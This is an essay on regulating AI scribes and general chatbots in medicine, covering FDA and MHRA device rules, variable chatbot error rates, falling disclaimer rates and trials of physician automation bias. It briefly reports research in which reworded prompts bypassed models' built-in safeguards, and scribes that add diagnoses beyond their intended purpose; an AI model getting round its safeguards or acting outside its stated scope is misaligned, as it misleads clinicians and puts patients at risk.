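Note-writing tools are spreading with official support. NHS England told hospital trusts in July that the NHS is increasingly using AI scribes, which it calls ambient voice technology (*Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, 2026). General chatbot use is harder to measure because doctors can use chatbots on their own phones without the hospital having a record.

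Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article, which reports that the body handling negligence claims for the NHS in England has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, has received referrals about doctors misusing AI systems. Some of these claims and referrals may involve regulated devices.

### Which language tools are medical devices

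Under a 2016 US law, software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued in January, explains the criteria.

1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals such as the trace from an electrocardiogram.
2. It works from medical information, such as a patient's symptoms, a laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
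3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

FDA thinks software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the doctor is unlikely to have time for the review. Software that gives a single recommendation normally fails the third criterion, because it should give a list of options. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules.

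British guidance on scribes starts from the manufacturer's claims. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) works through nine hypothetical products, and the table lists three of them alongside four of FDA's examples.

| Product | Regulator | Medical device? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe that drafts a summary for the clinician to edit | MHRA | No | It adds nothing to what the doctor and patient discussed |
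| The same scribe, advertised as guiding diagnosis | MHRA | Yes | The claim gives it a medical purpose |
| Scribe that can add suggested diagnoses as "insights" | MHRA | Yes | The feature has a medical purpose, despite a disclaimer |
| Service that matches a patient's details to published research | FDA | No, if it meets the fourth criterion | The clinician can read the research and decide |
| Software that suggests one diagnosis when others are highly improbable | FDA | FDA does not intend to enforce the rules | It fails only the third criterion |
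| Software that reads a scan and drafts the findings | FDA | Yes | It analyses an image |
| Software that raises an alarm for sepsis | FDA | Yes | The decision is urgent |

The first two scribes in the table differ only in their advertising. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objects that similar products could face different rules because of how companies market them, and that responsibility will fall on individual clinicians and trusts. The objection is strong from the point of view of a doctor checking a note, because both scribes could leave out the same allergy, but only the second scribe's manufacturer has to supply the instructions required for a medical device, including its limitations.

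The American position on scribes is less settled. FDA's guidance gives an example of software that turns a radiologist's own findings into a draft summary with a diagnostic recommendation. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Covington, treats this example as a first sign of approval for documentation tools. How FDA views other documentation tools remains unclear.

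In the US, software can avoid regulation as a device by providing clinicians with more information. To meet the fourth criterion for this exemption, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, users and patients, and the required inputs. The software or labelling should also describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including any patient groups in which its performance is untested or highly variable. Each output should identify missing or unexpected patient data. In one of FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram counts as a device because it does not disclose enough of this information.

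At FDA's online meeting *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that a function built on a language model may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables the clinician to review the basis for its recommendations. FDA has no specific advice on how a developer should test this with users.

The supplier of a general chatbot has no such incentive, because a product for which it claims no medical purpose doesn't need to meet the four criteria to fall outside the definition of a device. The doctor may therefore get less information about a chatbot that answers any medical question than about a narrow tool that lists treatments for kidney failure.

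### Why there is no normal error rate

A hospital can calculate how many bleeds a triage tool can be expected to miss, because the tool does one task at one threshold. A chatbot answers many kinds of questions, and its error rate can differ between them. Suppose it gets 2% of questions about drug doses wrong and 30% of questions about rare diseases. A doctor who asks nine dose questions for every rare-disease question will get errors in about 5% of answers. If the doctor moves to a clinic where half the questions are about rare diseases, the figure rises to 16%, even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

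People also have to agree on what counts as an error, which is much harder for a written summary than for a triage flag. Sánchez describes a study in which clinical experts assessed GPT-4's teaching summaries of 184 diseases. They judged 56.0% sufficient, 28.3% partially deficient and 15.8% inadequate. GPT-4's error rate on this task was about 16% or about 44%, depending on whether a partially deficient summary counts as an error.

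A language model's answers also vary. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, cite research in which outputs changed with the prompt, the supposed identity of the user, the context and the version of the model. In their own tests, they sent every question to every model three times to allow for variation. Two doctors who ask about the same patient in different words may get different advice, and neither can tell from one answer how much different wording would have changed it.

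A model can also change while keeping its name. Sharma and colleagues asked three 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o to explain mammograms, and counted how often the answers included a medical disclaimer. The May version included one in 11.7% of answers, the August version in 1.7% and the November version in none. The disclaimer rate measures caution, and accuracy may have changed differently.

### What "malfunction" can mean here

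The table applies the five premises of the argument for informing clinicians to two hypothetical mistakes. In the first, a general chatbot's answer to a doctor contains ten times the correct dose of a drug. In the second, an AI scribe that is not a medical device writes "no allergies" although the patient mentioned an allergy.

| Premise | The chatbot's dose | The scribe's note |
|---|---|---|
| A malfunction is a departure from intended performance | The supplier made no claim about doses | The supplier offered a summary of the conversation, and this one is false |
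| The documents state the performance and its limits | They need not mention doses | They may only tell users to check the draft |
| The information reaches the clinician | A disclaimer may appear in the answer | A reminder may appear beside the draft |
| The clinician can tell a departure from an expected error | There is no error rate for comparison | The clinician can spot the error from memory, but may not know the normal rate |
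| The clinician reports it and someone acts | The hospital may not know that anyone uses the chatbot | The hospital can collect such errors and complain to the supplier |

Neither product is a device, so neither mistake is a malfunction under device law, and the manufacturer's legal duty to report device malfunctions does not apply. The scribe can still malfunction in the ordinary sense because it has a defined job. One false note may be an expected error, but a sudden run of them would be good evidence that something had broken.

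A scribe that begins to suggest diagnoses would be a clearer case. MHRA recognises that products built on generative AI sometimes act outside their intended purpose, with or without prompting from the user. It does not consider that such an output in itself gives the product a new purpose, but it expects manufacturers to design products that behave consistently with the stated one. A doctor who knows that the scribe should only summarise can recognise an unrequested diagnosis as a fault, even if the diagnosis is correct.

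For the general chatbot, the first premise fails and the others can hardly be applied. The doctor can recognise a fault that would count as one in any subject, such as an answer that stops halfway or refers to somebody else's question. A wrong dose counts only as a wrong answer, not as a malfunction. The doctor may catch it from knowledge of the drug, but has no way to tell whether the chatbot has got worse since last month.

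### Disclaimers and the decision-support role

A supplier could try to limit a chatbot to decision support by instructing it to leave diagnosis and treatment to the doctor, but such instructions may not hold. According to research that Sharma and colleagues cite, language models readily produce the kind of decision support that a regulated device would give, in a wide range of scenarios and often without qualification. In other tests they cite, changing the prompt bypassed the models' built-in safeguards.

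Their own study measured whether models still warn users. They collected 500 medical questions of the kind patients search for online, 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin conditions. Between February and April 2025 they submitted these to models from five companies. An answer counted as having a disclaimer if it stated that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice, but not if it only told the user to see a doctor.

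| Release year | Models | Answers to questions with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26.3% |
| 2023 | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Grok Beta | 12.4% |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.97% |

The fall is large, but the starting figure comes from a single model. The figures for images are less reliable. The paper gives an average of 1.05% for 2025, but its own rates for the four models average about 10%, because Gemini 2.0 Flash still added a disclaimer to 68.8% of chest X-rays and about a quarter of the other images. The researchers used the models through the suppliers' programming interfaces, so the ordinary chat apps may have behaved differently. Newer models have since replaced all those in the table.

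Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to the seriousness of the question. That could protect patients who mistake a fluent answer for a doctor's opinion. It would help clinicians much less, because they already know that a chatbot has no medical licence, and they can't use a disclaimer to identify which answers are likely to be wrong.

Even when disclaimers were common, they were in the wrong places to help clinicians. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of its answers about drug safety and interactions, which a doctor might well look up. A warning that the model often confuses two drugs with similar names would be more useful than these disclaimers, but someone would first have to test whether it does.

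### Physicians who received wrong advice

If the product gives no warning, the doctor has to spot the error. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned trial to measure how far physicians follow a language model's mistakes. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results.

The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary reference sources. Half the physicians saw the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing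 which group each participant was in.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the second group chose the correct leading diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. The physicians were free to ignore the chatbot, and they knew more about its weaknesses than most doctors do.

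The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from good advice helping the first group. The written cases also had no patient who might have contradicted the chatbot. On the other hand, the physicians saw errors in half the cases, which gave them more chances to become suspicious than a doctor who meets one error a month.

GPT-4o is no longer a current model. A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether a nudge to think again would help 72 physicians trained in AI. It used ChatGPT-5.1, which OpenAI has also superseded. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but the trials are about how physicians respond to mistakes, and a better model does not obviously make physicians more alert.

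Physicians can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024), 50 physicians worked through difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4, another superseded model, had a median score of 76%, while those with only conventional resources had a median of 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. One untested explanation, suggested by Sánchez, is that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so physicians cannot easily tell when to accept the model's answer.

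Inexperienced doctors may have the most to gain and lose from using language models. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from publicly available models helped less experienced physicians but made no difference to specialists. The gains shrank markedly when a model's responses were biased. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies have used written cases or structured tasks. It tested spoken support during a simulated consultation, and it too reports a sign of overreliance.

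### Substitutes for a label

The most direct remedy is for suppliers to write an intended use statement for each task, with the same six elements as a device's. A supplier might offer a model "for drafting discharge letters from English-language consultations with adults, for the treating doctor to correct", and publish how often the drafts contain a serious error. This would restore the first premise. It is realistic for administrative tasks, because the MHRA's examples show that such a statement need not make the product a device. A statement for diagnosis would usually bring the product under device law, which gives suppliers of general chatbots a strong reason not to write one.

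A hospital can write its own scope rules without waiting for the supplier. For example, it could allow staff to use one approved chatbot to find guidelines and simplify letters, but forbid using it to calculate children's doses. Doctors could then at least recognise an out-of-scope question.

Such rules only cover tools that a hospital knows about. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* explicitly excludes people who use unauthorised applications outside their organisation's supervision. For approved purchases, it refers buyers to a national registry of scribe suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves. A doctor acting alone may struggle even to find out a scribe's legal status. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a preprint that predates the MHRA's July guidance, says that clinicians lack support for checking it.

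Links to sources help doctors check individual answers. If a chatbot recommends a dose and links to the guideline page that contains it, the doctor can check the figure in less than a minute. FDA's guidance calls for sources that the user can identify, such as a guideline with its date or version. A review that Sánchez cites also rates answers drawn from identified sources above answers that come only with a written justification.

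When a language model links to its sources, a doctor still has to open the links to check the answer, and the pages may not support it. Links also do little to reveal omissions, because an answer can cite three sound papers and still leave out the disease the patient has.

Sampling is the only one of these remedies that can show whether a tool is getting worse. It suits scribes best, because a reviewer can compare the note with a recording of the consultation. Suppose one note in ten normally contains an important error, and a hospital checks 50 notes a month. It would find ten or more bad notes by chance in about one month in 40. If the error rate doubled, it would find that many in 56% of months, so it would have about an 80% chance of noticing within two months. At ten minutes a note, checking would take a little over eight hours a month. The hospital would also need the patients' agreement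 to keep recordings.

There is no recording to compare with a chatbot's answer. A hospital could instead ask the chatbot the same 200 questions every week, several times each, and score its replies against agreed answers. A sudden change in the score would reveal an unannounced update, but only if the update affected the kinds of question in the set.

I would expect a hospital to get most from sampling its scribes and requiring links from its chatbots.

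### Textbooks and colleagues

Defenders of general chatbots can reply that doctors use them because they handle many kinds of task. A doctor may want to check a drug interaction, translate a leaflet and think through a puzzling rash in the same hour, and no supplier could write an intended use statement for each. Doctors already consult textbooks, search engines and colleagues without a stated sensitivity or a list of limitations, and their training consists largely of learning how far to trust each source.

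Regulators accept part of this. The MHRA does not regard software that simply reproduces a medical textbook as a device, even if a doctor uses it to help with a diagnosis. A chatbot that finds the right passage and shows it to the doctor does something similar, and asking for the documentation a device needs would be excessive.

The comparison with textbooks and colleagues is weaker when the chatbot writes the answer itself. Every reader of a textbook sees the same mistake, so one reader can report it and the publisher can correct it for everyone. A chatbot may give a wrong answer to one doctor and a correct one to the next. Doctors also learn over the years which colleagues are careful, but an update can change how a chatbot answers.

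Doctors also judge colleagues less well than the argument assumes. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and their diagnostic accuracy suffered to a similar extent in both cases. This counts against treating chatbots as a unique danger. But long experience with unlabelled human advice had not taught these physicians to catch its errors, so that experience is a poor reason to expect them to catch a chatbot's.
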